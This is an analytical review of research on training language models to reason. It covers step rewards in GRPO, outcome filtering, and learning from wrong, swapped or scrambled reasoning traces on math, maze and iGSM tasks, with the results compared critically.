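If the final answer is a weak guide to the quality of early steps, rewarding each step separately should help. In *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, Singh, Chen and colleagues (November 2026) tested whether it helps enough to justify the extra computation. They ran 1,668 training runs on six models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They estimated their main step reward, which resembles Setlur and colleagues' per-step credit, from four completions at each of five points in an attempt.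 These completions made up 91% of all text generated during training.

For Qwen2.5-1.5B on mathematics problems, the comparison with ordinary GRPO, which rewards only the answer, depended on what the researchers held equal.

| What was equal | Accuracy with step rewards, compared with answer rewards |
|---|---|
| Number of updates | 1.5 points higher |
| Training time | 7.8 points lower |
| Generated tokens | 14.3 points lower |

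With the same number of tokens, ordinary GRPO made 584 updates and the version with step rewards made 50. The gap in training time was smaller because the completions are quick to generate in large batches and the model does not train on them. Using one completion per point instead of four cut the step-reward version's deficit to 6.8 points at equal tokens and 2.2 points at equal time. The researchers also trained four versions of the step reward for as long as ordinary GRPO took to use up its token budget, and none did better than ordinary GRPO.

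The advantage per update was not reliable either. In a separate study with different training settings, a small step reward made no clear difference after the same number of updates, and a large one lowered accuracy by 12.4 points.

These results are strong evidence against this kind of step reward for small models with short solutions. The main runs limited solutions to 380 tokens, but Emadi's analysis suggests that step rewards should matter most in long ones. Singh and colleagues also measured only the accuracy of final answers, so their results do not show whether step rewards made the reasoning more valid. There is little reason to expect that they did, because this kind of reward, like Setlur and colleagues' version, credits steps for leading to the right answer, whether or not the steps are valid. Singh and colleagues did not test rewards from a judge that reads the steps.

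Singh and colleagues used a small predictor to select problems that the model would solve about half the time, so that fewer groups of attempts would all succeed or all fail. With the same number of tokens, this raised accuracy by 1.7 points for Qwen3-0.6B and 0.8 points for Qwen2.5-1.5B, with no significant gain for the other four models on the same pool of problems. Ordinary GRPO came within half a point of those gains when the researchers doubled its initial learning rate, which sets the size of each update.

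## Why can traces that end in wrong answers still teach?

An outcome filter lets some flawed traces through, but it also discards some that are mostly sound. *Shape of Thought* (Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of each from the same problem. The task is to choose four courses from English, algebra, geometry, history, art and Latin, including English and at least one of the two mathematics courses. There are nine ways to do it. One trace correctly split the choices into those with both mathematics courses, those with only algebra and those with only geometry. But it counted six ways to choose two courses from history, art and Latin, instead of three, and got 3 + 6 + 6 = 15, so an outcome filter discards it. Another trace counted the choices with both mathematics courses three times and left out the rest, but the filter keeps it because its total, 3 + 3 + 3 = 9, is correct.

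Whether the discarded traces are worth keeping depends on what other training data is available. Training on wrong traces (those with a wrong final answer, whatever their steps) usually improves a model, and in some experiments it helps more than training on human-written solutions. It seldom helps more than training on a similar number of correct traces from the same model.

### Wrong traces against human-written and correct ones

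Chandra and colleagues compared training on the human-written solutions that come with a dataset, on model-written traces with correct answers, and on model-written traces with wrong answers. For the MATH problems, a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model wrote 64 traces per problem. The researchers picked one correct and one wrong trace at random for each problem, where both existed. This gave them 5,809 correct and 6,076 wrong traces, compared with 7,500 human solutions. They then fine-tuned smaller models on each set and recorded the best test accuracy during training. The table shows the results for Gemma-2-2B. Countdown problems involve combining three or four given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target, and MBPP consists of short Python programming problems.

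| Task | No training, four examples in the prompt | Human solutions | Wrong traces | Correct traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 17% | 17% | 19% | 23% |
| GSM8K | 25% | 29% | 40% | 38% |
| Countdown | 6% | – | 16% | 36% |
| MBPP | – | 22% | 26% | 29% |

Gemma-2-2B scored no higher on MATH after training on the human solutions than it did with four examples in its prompt. When the researchers repeated the MATH training five times, the average scores were 16.2% for human solutions, 18.3% for wrong traces and 22.3% for correct ones. Scores varied by less than a point between runs, so the order is not due to chance in a single run. But wrong traces led human solutions by only about ten of the 500 test problems, and a different set of problems might have reduced or reversed that lead.

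GSM8K is the only task in the table on which training on wrong traces worked better than training on correct ones. The 27-billion-parameter model made so few mistakes there that the researchers could collect only 594 wrong traces, so they cut the other sets to the same size. The wrong traces all came from problems that the model sometimes failed, while the correct ones were a random sample from the problems it could solve. The wrong set therefore probably contained harder problems, which could easily account for its two-point lead.

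The benefit also depended on the student model. Qwen2.5-1.5B already solved 53% of the MATH test without any examples. Its best scores were 56% with human solutions, 53% with Gemma's wrong traces and 52% with Gemma's correct ones.

*Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision* (Yuan, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) reports larger gains from wrong traces. The teachers were Qwen2.5 models that other researchers had trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length. Each teacher wrote one trace for each of the harder MATH training problems. The students were larger Qwen2.5 models without that training. The table gives average accuracy over five tests, four in mathematics and one in science.

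| Student | Teacher | No training | Wrong traces | All traces | Correct traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 1.5 billion | 30.7% | 43.8% | 45.6% | 50.8% |
| 14 billion parameters | 7 billion | 35.9% | 50.3% | 50.0% | 53.2% |
| 32 billion parameters | 14 billion | 38.9% | 55.9% | 58.7% | 59.8% |

Training on wrong traces alone raised the 7-billion-parameter student's average by 13 points. According to the paper's text, this beat training on all the traces, but the reported results were 43.8% for wrong traces and 45.6% for all traces. Training on only the correct traces gave every student its best average, even though there were fewer of them, so the outcome filter was worth using in this experiment.

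The gains from wrong traces are hard to explain as memorised solution paths, since those paths led to wrong answers, and they fit the elicitation hypothesis better. The smallest teacher averaged 30.9% on the same tests, about the same as its untrained student, so it probably had little mathematics to pass on. Part of the student's gain may not be reasoning. Before training, it scored 14.1% on GPQA-Diamond, below the 25% expected from random guessing, so it must often have failed to give a usable answer. After training on wrong traces it scored 35.9%, slightly more than the 33.3% it reached with correct ones. A trace that works through a problem and ends with a clearly marked answer can teach that format even if the answer is wrong.

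The form of the teacher's traces also mattered more than the teacher's accuracy. The 7-billion-parameter student scored 71.2% on MATH after training on all the traces of the 1.5-billion-parameter teacher, compared with 67.2% after training on those of a 32-billion-parameter model that had not been trained to reason at length.

### What else an outcome filter removes

A filter that removes wrong answers also changes the mix of problems. Suppose a training set has 500 easy problems, which the teacher solves in 90% of attempts, and 500 hard ones, which it solves in 10%. With one trace per problem, the filter keeps about 450 traces for easy problems and 50 for hard ones. Hard problems fall from half of the set to a tenth. If hard problems need longer solutions, most of the long traces disappear as well.

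A developer can restore the balance between easy and hard problems by sampling hard problems more often, but this also brings in more traces that reach the right answer through flawed reasoning. Another option is to keep some of the wrong attempts, which reinforcement learning already uses. A fair test of the filter has to separate the effect of the changed mix of problems from the effect of having fewer traces.

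In *OpenThoughts*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) compared answer filters using equal numbers of traces, as part of more than 1,000 experiments on how to build an open training set for reasoning models. They collected 63,200 traces from DeepSeek-R1, applied each filter, and drew 31,600 of the remaining traces. For comparison, they also drew 31,600 at random without filtering. They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on each set. The table shows the results for traces on mathematics problems.

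| Training traces | Mathematics tests | Science tests |
|---|---|---|
| All 63,200 | 65.6% | 46.4% |
| Random half | 64.8% | 46.7% |
| Shortest answers | 63.7% | 46.7% |
| Answers that a GPT model had approved | 61.4% | 48.3% |

Training on the approved answers gave a mathematics score 3.4 points lower than training on the random half, which had the same number of traces. Each score has a standard error of about one point, so chance in the testing alone is unlikely to explain the gap, though the standard errors may not cover variation between training runs. The science score was slightly higher with the approved answers. Across mathematics, programming and science, no filter clearly improved on keeping every trace, and Guha and colleagues left answer filtering out of their final set of 1.2 million examples.

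This is good evidence that an answer filter can be useless or mildly harmful when the teacher is strong. It applies less to weak teachers, whose discarded traces probably contain more serious errors. The check also used a model to judge answers, so it may have rejected some correct answers to hard problems. Guha and colleagues did not measure which problems the filter removed, so a loss of hard problems is a likely but unproven explanation.

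*Hint Tuning* directly measures what a filter removed, but its accuracy results are weaker. The method aims to shorten a reasoning model's answers. The model writes traces for 1,000 problems, and a related model without long reasoning tries each problem with more and more of the trace as a hint. The training set keeps only as much of the trace as the related model needed. Keeping only the 421 traces with correct answers mostly removed long traces on difficult problems, and the standard deviation of trace length fell from about 36,300 tokens to 8,300.

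The model trained on all 1,000 traces led by two problems out of 30 on the 2025 AIME (50.0% against 43.3%) and by six out of 30 on HMMT25, another mathematics competition (53.3% against 33.3%). If a model solves about half the problems on a test of this size, the standard error of its score is 9 points, and the standard error of the difference between two such models is about 13. The AIME gap is well within that range, and the 20-point gap on HMMT25 could also be chance.

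Other scores in the paper suggest that it partly was. In the main results, which average 16 attempts per problem, what appears to be the same method scored 59.4% on AIME and 32.7% on HMMT25. The filtered model's HMMT25 score was almost the same, at 33.3%. The original model scored 73.3% on AIME in the filtering comparison, so both training sets made it worse on that test. The comparison also changes both the filter and the number of traces, so it cannot show which of the two mattered.

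An example from outside mathematics also supports judging traces by more than their results. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) describes an AI agent that learns to carry out the later training stages of other language models. The researchers selected its training examples either by how an earlier agent had behaved or by the result it had achieved. Selecting by behaviour gave an overall score of 30.66, compared with 26.13 for selecting by result. The agent trained on examples with good results improved models in eight of the 12 settings, against seven for the agent trained on well-behaved examples. However, it never completed a successful run in two settings, while the other agent completed at least one in every setting.

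### Local slips and errors that spread

How much a model can learn from a wrong trace depends on the kind of error. A local slip makes one step wrong, but the later steps are still valid operations on a wrong number. Other errors, such as misreading the question, can make every later step useless.

The share of valid steps in a wrong trace depends on whether errors spread to later steps. As a rough example, suppose that a trace has 20 steps, each with a 5% chance of an error, and that any error spoils the answer. An outcome filter then discards the roughly 64% of traces that contain an error. If each error leaves the other steps valid, the discarded traces average 1.6 errors each, and 92% of their steps are valid. If the first error invalidates every later step, only 39% are.

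Yuan, Xiao and colleagues describe a local slip by one of their weak teachers, which had to find the last digit of a count. The teacher worked out that the count was $2^{10} + 3^{10} + \dots + 11^{10}$ and took the last digit of each term. It got nine of the ten digits right but wrote that $5^{10}$ ends in 0 instead of 5, so it answered 0 instead of 5. A student trained on all of that teacher's traces kept the same structure and solved the problem.

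Fine-tuning makes both slips and valid steps more likely, but valid steps recur across traces, while slips tend to vary. A student model trained on one trace where $5^{10}$ ends in 0, and many where powers of 5 end in 5, will probably learn the right rule. Errors that recur, such as cancelling digits in fractions, aren't corrected this way. Chandra and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Alex Havrilla and Maia Iyer, which found that language models are robust to many local slips in their training data but very sensitive to errors that corrupt later steps.

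Chandra and colleagues read a few of their own traces to check the reasoning. Of ten traces with wrong answers from the Gemma teacher, six had only minor problems and four were wrong throughout. Of ten with correct answers, four had wrong reasoning. For a 14-billion-parameter Qwen teacher, seven of ten traces with wrong answers had only minor problems, and two of ten with correct answers had wrong reasoning. The samples are tiny, but they suggest that traces with correct and wrong answers differ less in the quality of their steps than in their answers.

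The researchers then tested how much bad reasoning a student model can tolerate in its training data. They prompted the Gemma teacher to write solutions in which every step used invented formulas, and mixed these with correct traces. One problem is to find how many lemons are needed for 4 gallons of lemonade if 24 lemons make 32 gallons. The flawed solution multiplies the ratio by the square root of 24, divides by the cube root of 4 and gets 9.26 lemons instead of 3.

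| Share of fully flawed traces | Gemma-2-2B's accuracy on MATH | Loss at the start of training |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23% | 0.57 |
| 25% | 18% | 0.55 |
| 50% | 14% | 0.59 |
| 75% | 12% | 0.58 |
| 100% | 8% | 0.59 |

When trained only on flawed traces, the student did worse than the untrained model, which scored 12% with no examples in its prompt. When trained on ordinary wrong traces, it scored 19%, about the same as with the mixture that was a quarter flawed. Since traces without any valid steps made the student worse, this is fairly strong evidence that ordinary wrong traces teach through their valid steps. It also shows that the right format and length are not enough, at least on MATH.

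Wrong traces teach less in Countdown. One problem is to make 57 from 50, 42, 63 and 86. A correct trace ends with 86 − 50 + 63 − 42. A wrong one contains a few attempted operations and ends with 86 − 42 + 50 − 63, which equals 31, as its solution. Some of its arithmetic steps may be valid, but the main task is to search for a combination that works, and the search failed. Training on this trace also teaches the student to stop searching before finding a solution.

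Both sets had 7,131 traces from the same teacher, so differences in style or quantity are unlikely to explain the gap between 16% and 36%. Llama-3.1-8B had a similar gap (21% against 38%), as did Qwen2.5-1.5B (18% against 34%). Yet all three students did better after training on wrong traces than with four examples in the prompt. The researchers had kept a wrong trace only if its final expression obeyed the rules, so the students could still learn how to write a valid attempt.

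### Wrong traces and intrinsic dimensionality

Mixing in wrong traces can also hurt performance on simple word problems. Prasad, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality*, trained Gemma-3 4B on GSM8K traces from a larger Gemma model, using either short explanations of one or two sentences or traces of unrestricted length. They tested the student on GSM8K and five altered or harder versions of it. When half of the traces ended in wrong answers, the overall score fell from 32.6% to 20.6% for the short traces and from 42.0% to 29.2% for the unrestricted ones.

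The researchers explain the drop through intrinsic dimensionality, which measures how much of a model has to change before it can do a task. They freeze the model's existing numbers and add a limited quantity of new, adjustable ones. They train the model with many different quantities and find the smallest one that brings its accuracy on the training problems up to a fixed level:

$$d_{\text{int}} = \min\{d : A(d) \ge \tau\}$$

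$d$ is the number of adjustable parameters, $A(d)$ is the model's accuracy with them, and $\tau$ is the required accuracy, which was 63% for this model. If every trace about fractions uses repeated division, one small change to the model might fit them all. If many traces end in unrelated wrong answers, no single rule produces those answers, so the model needs more parameters to fit the exceptions.

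For traces in the short style, the model needed 3.9 million adjustable numbers when the traces were correct and 2.7 billion when half were wrong. For the unrestricted style, the requirement rose from 2.1 million to 257 million. Across 14 styles of trace, those with lower intrinsic dimensionality, meaning that the model needed fewer adjustable numbers, generally gave higher test scores. The rank correlation was 0.93, where 1 means the two orders match perfectly.

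The number of adjustable parameters a model needs to reach a fixed accuracy is some evidence of whether it has learned a general procedure or memorised solution paths, since a general procedure should take less room to store. But this measure is not independent of accuracy, because a model trained on traces that teach badly, for whatever reason, will need more parameters to reach the same accuracy. The fall in test scores is therefore more direct evidence that the wrong traces did harm.

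This result seems to conflict with the GSM8K experiment in which wrong traces taught Gemma-2-2B as much as correct ones. The amount of training may explain the difference. Chandra and colleagues used 594 traces, which may be enough to teach a student to work step by step but not to teach it much mathematics. Prasad and colleagues' full sets of correct traces in these two styles had about 7,000. Errors in the traces should matter more as the student learns more from their content. Neither experiment tested this by varying the size of the set, and the students and tests also differed.

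### Closeness to the student's own style

Chandra and colleagues favour two explanations: these traces can still contain valid steps, and a student model learns more easily from text that resembles what it would write itself. At the start of training, Gemma-2-2B predicted the larger Gemma model's traces better than the human solutions. Its loss was about 0.57 on the traces, whether their answers were correct or wrong, and 0.86 on the human solutions.

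To test this, the researchers had the larger Gemma model rewrite the human solutions in its own words, following the same logical steps. Training on the rewritten solutions raised the best MATH score from 17% to 20% for Gemma-2-2B and from 30% to 37% for Gemma-2-9B. Training on the larger model's own correct traces brought Gemma-2-9B to 34%. Since the rewrites were meant to keep each solution's method and answer, correctness cannot easily explain the improvement.

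Closeness may not fully explain the gain either. The researchers measured closeness by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the student is choosing among at each point. Rewriting lowered perplexity only from 4.00 to 3.87. In the paper's example, the rewritten solution is more explicit than the human one and, unlike it, ends with the answer line the test prompt requires. Fuller explanations or a better match with the test format could have produced some of the gain.

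Models sometimes learn more from the traces of related models than from those of stronger ones, which also fits the idea. Guha and colleagues found that a Qwen student learned more mathematics from QwQ-32B, another Qwen model, than from DeepSeek-R1 (71.6% against 64.8%), although DeepSeek-R1 scores higher on several tests. *Hint Tuning* reports that the model learned more from its own traces than from DeepSeek-R1's, though only on the same two 30-problem tests. The researchers did not isolate closeness from other differences between the teachers in either case.

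Closeness alone does not make a trace useful for training. The fully flawed traces, with a starting loss of 0.59, were about as predictable to Gemma-2-2B as the correct ones, yet training on them reduced its accuracy to 8%. A student's own traces should be the closest, but Gemma-2-2B reached only 15% after training on its own wrong traces, compared with 19% after training on the larger model's. It had produced 7,044 wrong traces, so a shortage of examples does not explain the gap. Llama-3.1-8B, however, learned about as much from its own correct traces (23%) as from Gemma's (22%), perhaps because it was a more capable teacher for itself.

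Prasad and colleagues' results suggest the same thing. Across their 14 styles, lower perplexity correlated with higher scores (rank correlation 0.82). But when they inserted eight irrelevant steps from other problems into each short trace, perplexity rose only from 2.73 to 2.86, while the student's overall score fell from 32.6% to 11.7%. The inserted steps were ordinary, predictable sentences about arithmetic. Training on whole traces from unrelated problems would be a stricter test of whether the content matters.

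## Does what a trace says have to be right at all?

Researchers have tested how much the content of a trace matters by training models on traces from other problems or traces with their words in random order. The results depend on the task. Traces from the wrong problem helped a great deal in one set of maze experiments. On arithmetic problems they worked slightly worse than no traces, and valid content mattered most when a solution needed many steps in sequence.

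### Search traces from the wrong maze

In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained models to find a path from a start to a goal in a maze of 30 by 30 cells. Their traces came from A*, a standard search algorithm. A* keeps an "open list" of cells it has reached but not yet explored. Each cell's score is the number of moves from the start plus the remaining distance to the goal, ignoring walls, and A* explores the cell with the lowest score next. A cell that is 5 moves from the start, and 3 columns and 4 rows from the goal, scores 12. Each line of the trace records one cell that A* adds to the open list or explores. A program can replay the trace and reject it if, for example, the search enters a wall or explores a cell that is not on the open list.

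The researchers trained models with about 380 million parameters from scratch on 500,000 mazes. Some models learned from correct paths alone, some from correct paths with their A* traces, and some from correct paths with swapped traces, which A* had generated for other mazes. The path after a swapped trace was still correct for the maze the model was given.

| Training mazes | Traces | Correct paths, same kind of maze | Valid traces among those | Correct paths, long corridors | Correct paths, caves |
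|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No loops | None | 10.0% | – | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| No loops | A* | 79.9% | 97.7% | 54.0% | 0.0% |
| No loops | Swapped | 83.3% | 0% | 52.6% | 11.7% |
| Random walls | A* | 56.2% | 81.1% | 19.9% | 62.1% |
| Random walls | Swapped | 89.1% | 0% | 29.0% | 95.4% |

Models trained on swapped traces did about as well as those trained on valid ones for mazes without loops, and much better for mazes with random walls. The lead with random walls remained when the researchers repeated the training from different starting weights (86.8% against 64.9%). Some of this lead may come from valid traces being harder to write, since a model that has to follow the actual maze can make mistakes before it gives a path, and there are few such mistakes to make in a trace for some other maze. Across all five kinds of test maze, 31% of the traces from the random-wall model trained on valid traces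 contained text that the checking program could not read, compared with 4% for the model trained on swapped traces.

Reinforcement learning with GRPO did not reliably improve the traces either. For the model trained on random-wall mazes, it raised accuracy on that kind of maze from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of correct paths with valid traces fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. For the model trained on mazes without loops, accuracy rose from 79.9% to 89.6% and trace validity stayed at about 98%.

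Valmeekam and colleagues also fine-tuned a pretrained model, Qwen3-8B, on 50,000 mazes without loops, with the A* traces written out in English. They describe the results as largely consistent with their main experiment, but the benefit of swapped traces disappeared. On new mazes of the same kind, the model solved 99.7% after training without traces and 98.0% after training on swapped ones. On mazes with long corridors, it solved 78.2% without traces, 76.6% with swapped traces and 99.3% with valid ones. Irrelevant traces helped the model in the main experiment, which had learned very little from paths alone, but not Qwen3-8B, which could solve most of the mazes without traces.

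### Word problems that a program can check

*Physics of Language Models* (Ye, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced iGSM, a program that generates artificial word problems in the style of GSM8K. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, September 2026) used it to repeat the swapping experiment on arithmetic. iGSM works in four steps.

1. It picks things from several layers, such as habitats, animals and organs, and links some of them. Each link stands for a number, such as the number of manatees in each salt marsh.
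2. It makes each number either a constant or a formula that uses other quantities. This produces a dependency graph, in which an arrow runs from each quantity to every quantity computed from it.
3. It writes one sentence for each number, puts the sentences in random order and asks for one quantity.
4. It writes a solution that computes only the quantities needed for the answer, each one after those it depends on.

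All arithmetic is modulo 23, which means keeping only the remainder after division by 23, so every value is a whole number from 0 to 22.

In an example problem from Puduppully and colleagues, each manatee has 18 ilea (parts of the intestine). Each salt marsh has 3 more manatees than each manatee has ilea, and each manatee has as many salivary glands as each salt marsh has manatees. Each estuary has 2 walruses. The question is how many organs a salt marsh has.

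| Quantity | Calculation | Value modulo 23 |
|---|---|---|
| Ilea per manatee | given | 18 |
| Manatees per salt marsh | 3 + 18 | 21 |
| Salivary glands per manatee | same as manatees per salt marsh | 21 |
| Organs per manatee | 21 + 18 = 39 | 16 |
| Organs per salt marsh | 21 × 16 = 336 | 14 |

No sentence defines the total organs per manatee, so the solver has to work out that it means ilea plus salivary glands, and has to ignore the walruses.

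The generator measures difficulty by the number of operations in the solution. If $t_a$ is the number of arrows into a needed quantity $a$, counting any constant in its formula as one arrow, then

$$\text{op} = \sum_a \max\{1,\; t_a - 1\}$$

Adding four quantities takes three operations, and stating a constant or copying a value counts as one. No quantity in the salt marsh problem has more than two arrows into it, so each of its five quantities counts as one operation, for a total of five.

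Since the generator knows the whole dependency graph, a program can check a model's trace in four ways:

1. The trace defines every symbol before using it.
2. Each step uses exactly the quantities that the dependency graph prescribes.
3. The arithmetic is correct modulo 23.
4. The trace ends by defining the quantity in the question.

Writing 21 × 16 = 15 would fail the arithmetic check. Adding ilea to manatees per salt marsh instead of to salivary glands would fail the dependency check, even though both sums are 21 + 18. The program does not check how a step combines its quantities, so a trace can pass and still give a wrong answer. This happened on 20 of 4,096 problems with 15 operations and 109 of 4,096 problems with 23 operations.

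### Why swapped traces fail on longer problems

Puduppully and colleagues trained small models (124 million parameters) from scratch on problems with up to 15 operations, then tested them on problems with up to 23. A model that always answered 0 would score about 15%, because a chain of products equals zero if any factor is zero.

| Training traces | All problems up to 15 operations | 5 operations | 11 operations | 15 operations | 20 operations | 23 operations |
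|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 98.8% | 83.3% | 58.0% |
| None | 87.6% | 98.2% | 48.9% | 24.7% | 18.0% | 17.7% |
| Swapped | 81.7% | 96.5% | 29.7% | 19.9% | 16.5% | 17.4% |

The model trained on swapped traces answered 82% of the in-distribution problems correctly, although every trace it wrote was about quantities from other problems. The model trained without traces did slightly better, so the swapped traces didn't help. Small models can evidently solve short problems without written working, and 57% of these problems have five operations or fewer. At 15 operations, the model trained on valid traces solved nearly every problem, while models trained without valid traces solved a quarter or fewer. Beyond the training range, the model trained on swapped traces scored between 16% and 18%, little better than always answering 0. A second training run gave scores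 within five points of the first.

Puduppully and colleagues suggest a reason why the maze results were so different. The unfamiliar mazes had new layouts on a grid of the same size, whereas harder iGSM problems need more operations in sequence. A language model can do only a limited amount of sequential calculation before it produces the next token, so on a long problem it has to write down intermediate results to use later. Extra text can also help by giving the model more room to calculate in parallel. The researchers cite earlier work in which meaningless filler tokens helped on a task that can be split into parallel parts, but did not seem to replace ordinary step-by-step working. A trace from the wrong maze may work partly like filler, and it also shows the model how cells connect and how a search spreads. Neither team tested this by replacing the swapped traces with filler.

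### Scrambled steps that still carry information

Puduppully and colleagues also scrambled the beginning of each trace and left the rest intact. The scrambled portion ranged from the first 10% of the sentences to all of them, and they shuffled all the tokens in that portion together. Because they scrambled whole sentences, the 10% setting affected 21% of the tokens.

| Sentences scrambled | All problems up to 15 operations | 15 operations | 20 operations | 23 operations |
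|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100.0% | 98.8% | 83.3% | 58.0% |
| 10% | 99.9% | 98.5% | 83.9% | 60.1% |
| 30% | 98.6% | 74.9% | 43.5% | 27.8% |
| 50% | 93.5% | 42.9% | 18.4% | 15.0% |
| 100% | 66.6% | 4.8% | 1.8% | 1.2% |

The models learned to write a scrambled block followed by readable steps, so none of their traces passed the validity check. Scrambling 10% of the sentences barely lowered scores, even on the longest problems, but scores fell further as more sentences were scrambled. Models trained with 75% or more of the sentences scrambled mostly failed to finish their answers on the longer problems, so their near-zero scores probably understate what they could work out.

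The scrambled blocks contained useful information. In one trace from the model trained at the 30% setting, two of the readable steps used the numbers 13 and 22 from the block. These were the correct values of two quantities that were never properly defined in the trace, and the final answer was right. In another problem, the model took a 5 from the block where it needed a 19, and the error carried through to the answer. So even when a trace is invalid, the model may have calculated the right intermediate results and written them in a form that neither the checking program nor a person could follow.

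The steps at the start of a trace are also the easiest to work out without writing them down, since they depend on few earlier results. This may be why light scrambling did so little harm. On problems with 15 operations, the model trained on fully scrambled traces scored 4.8%, compared with 24.7% for the model trained on no traces, so the experiment does not show that a model could manage without any readable steps.

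### Correct answers with invalid traces

The model trained only on valid traces still produced invalid ones, even when its answers were correct. On problems with 15 operations, 0.5% of its correct answers came with invalid traces. The share rose to 7.5% at 20 operations and 31.6% at 23. Valmeekam and colleagues saw a similar drop in validity when they trained a model on A* traces of 1,000 to 3,500 tokens. On mazes within that range, 87.9% of its correct paths had valid traces, but only 51.8% did on mazes that needed 4,000 to 4,500 tokens.

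The iGSM increase came from invalid traces becoming more common. The fraction of them that reached the right answer stayed at about a third at every level from 20 to 23 operations, but the share of all traces that were invalid rose from 20% to 58%, which left fewer valid traces to produce correct answers.

Of the 750 correct answers with invalid traces at 23 operations, 352 had traces the program could not read, sometimes because of a single undefined symbol. Another 14 misused a symbol in some other way. None contained an arithmetic error. The remaining 384 had no errors when checked on their own and failed only when the program compared them with the problem, usually because a step used the wrong quantity. In most of these cases, the wrong quantity or result happened to have the right value, or a later step multiplied the mistake by zero. In one problem, the model used the number of cells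 in the wrong organ of a cheetah, but the number of those organs per cheetah was 0, so the product was 0 either way.

Such coincidences are common when there are only 23 possible values and many of them are zero, so the 31.6% figure is weak evidence of how often they occur in ordinary mathematics. The figure also depends on how well the model was trained. Using the same training recipe, Ye and colleagues reported that 76.8% of their model's solutions at 23 operations were fully valid, compared with 39.7% for Puduppully and colleagues' model. If a third of the better model's invalid traces also reached the right answer, only about 9% of its correct answers would have invalid traces. Two of Puduppully and colleagues' runs differed by about ten points in accuracy at this length, although 68% of correct answers had valid traces in both.

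### Asking a different question about the same problem

Ye and colleagues had been much more positive, concluding from iGSM that their models had learned to reason instead of memorising solution templates. The models solved problems with more operations than any in training, and the researchers had kept the test problems' solution templates out of the training data. The models also wrote the shortest possible solutions, almost never computing a quantity that the answer did not need. Ye and colleagues took this as evidence of planning, because a model has to know which quantities matter before it can leave the others out.

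One of two problems Puduppully and colleagues found with the argument from short solutions is that the training traces were always as short as possible, so the models could have copied that habit. When the researchers trained a model on traces that computed every quantity in the problem, only 40% of its traces for 15-operation problems were minimal, compared with 99.9% after the usual training. That model still solved 68.7% of 23-operation problems, compared with 58.0% for the model trained on minimal traces. The difference is close to the usual variation between runs, but it is no evidence that solving longer problems requires minimal traces.

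Second, every training question asked for the last quantity in the dependency graph, the one that no other quantity depends on, so a model could look selective by always computing towards that quantity, whatever the question asked. To separate these explanations, the researchers kept the problem text and asked for a different quantity, a test Ye and colleagues had also used. If the salt marsh problem asks only for the number of salivary glands per manatee, the two steps about organs become unnecessary, and a model that plans from the question should stop before them.

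On problems that originally had 20 operations, re-asking raised the share of correctly answered problems whose traces had unnecessary steps from 0.4% to 3.7%. On problems with many more irrelevant sentences, the share rose from 1.3% to 9.6%. Between 89% and 97% of the extra quantities were ones the original question needed, although such quantities were only 18–28% of those the model could have added. The models had clearly learned to work towards the last quantity. But more than 90% of the correctly answered problems still had minimal traces after the question changed, so this habit does not explain most of the models' behaviour, and Puduppully and colleagues overstate the result when they say that minimality "fails" on this test.

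Ye and colleagues also froze a trained model, gave it a problem followed by the name of one quantity, and trained a small classifier on its internal state to predict whether the answer needed that quantity. For problems with 23 operations, the classifier was right 94.7% of the time before the model had written any of its solution. When a model included an unnecessary quantity in its solution to a re-asked problem, the classifier often predicted that the quantity was needed, which suggests that the mistake occurred before the model began to write.

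Puduppully and colleagues did not examine internal states, so this evidence stands. The evidence against memorised templates also stands, because their own model wrote valid traces with correct answers for 77.0% of problems with 20 operations, five more than in any problem it trained on. But we can no longer infer from a short, tidy trace that a model planned its solution.

### Structure and style in long traces

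The maze and iGSM models were trained only on their one task. Models with extensive pretraining might have less to learn from a trace, because they have already learned a lot of mathematics. Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 4,618 correct traces from QwQ-32B-Preview, a model that reasons at length. This raised the Qwen model's average score on four mathematics tests from 56.7% to 66.3%. They then damaged the traces in various ways and repeated the training.

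Replacing 70% of the digits with random ones still gave an average of 62.0%, but replacing all of them lowered the average to 2.7%. Removing every sentence with a word such as "wait" or "but" gave 63.0%, and traces with wrong final answers also kept most of the gain. The researchers also divided each trace into steps and shuffled them, deleted them or replaced them with steps from other problems, leaving the written solution at the end intact.

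| Change to the steps | A third of steps | Two thirds | All steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled | 62.3% | 57.2% | 56.1% |
| Deleted | 62.3% | 53.5% | 49.5% |
| Replaced with steps from other problems | 63.7% | 52.0% | 44.5% |

Li and colleagues' results support a weaker claim than their conclusion that the structure of a trace matters and the content of individual steps hardly does. Corrupting 70% of the digits lowered the average score by 4.3 points, nearly half the gain from training on intact traces, and changing a third of the steps lowered it about as much. The averages are also noisy, since a quarter of each comes from the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME. For example, removing 20% of the sentences with reasoning words appeared to do more harm than removing 50%.

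"Structure" here also includes much of a trace's content about its problem. Replacing every step with one from another problem is close to swapping whole traces, and it left the student 12 points worse than before training. It was also worse than deleting the steps, just as swapped traces were worse than no traces in iGSM. Compared with training on intact traces, it lowered scores more on harder problems, from 89.2% to 77.0% on MATH500 and from 58.5% to 41.1% on OlympiadBench, where the student's answers after intact training were about twice as long as on MATH500. A pretrained student can apparently learn from traces with many wrong numbers, but only if the steps follow from one another.

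In *Style over Substance*, Lippmann and Yang (2025) tested whether a student model could learn from an imitation of a reasoning model's style. They prompted GPT-4o, which had no special training for long reasoning, to restate the problem, try different approaches, check its results and use phrases such as "Wait" and "What if". They fine-tuned three models on about 18,000 of these imitations or on the same number of traces from DeepSeek-R1. Both sets included only traces with correct answers.

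| Student | Test | Before training | DeepSeek-R1 traces | GPT-4o imitations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | MATH500 | 36.4% | 68.4% | 64.2% |
| Ministral, 8 billion | MATH500 | 52.8% | 78.2% | 77.0% |
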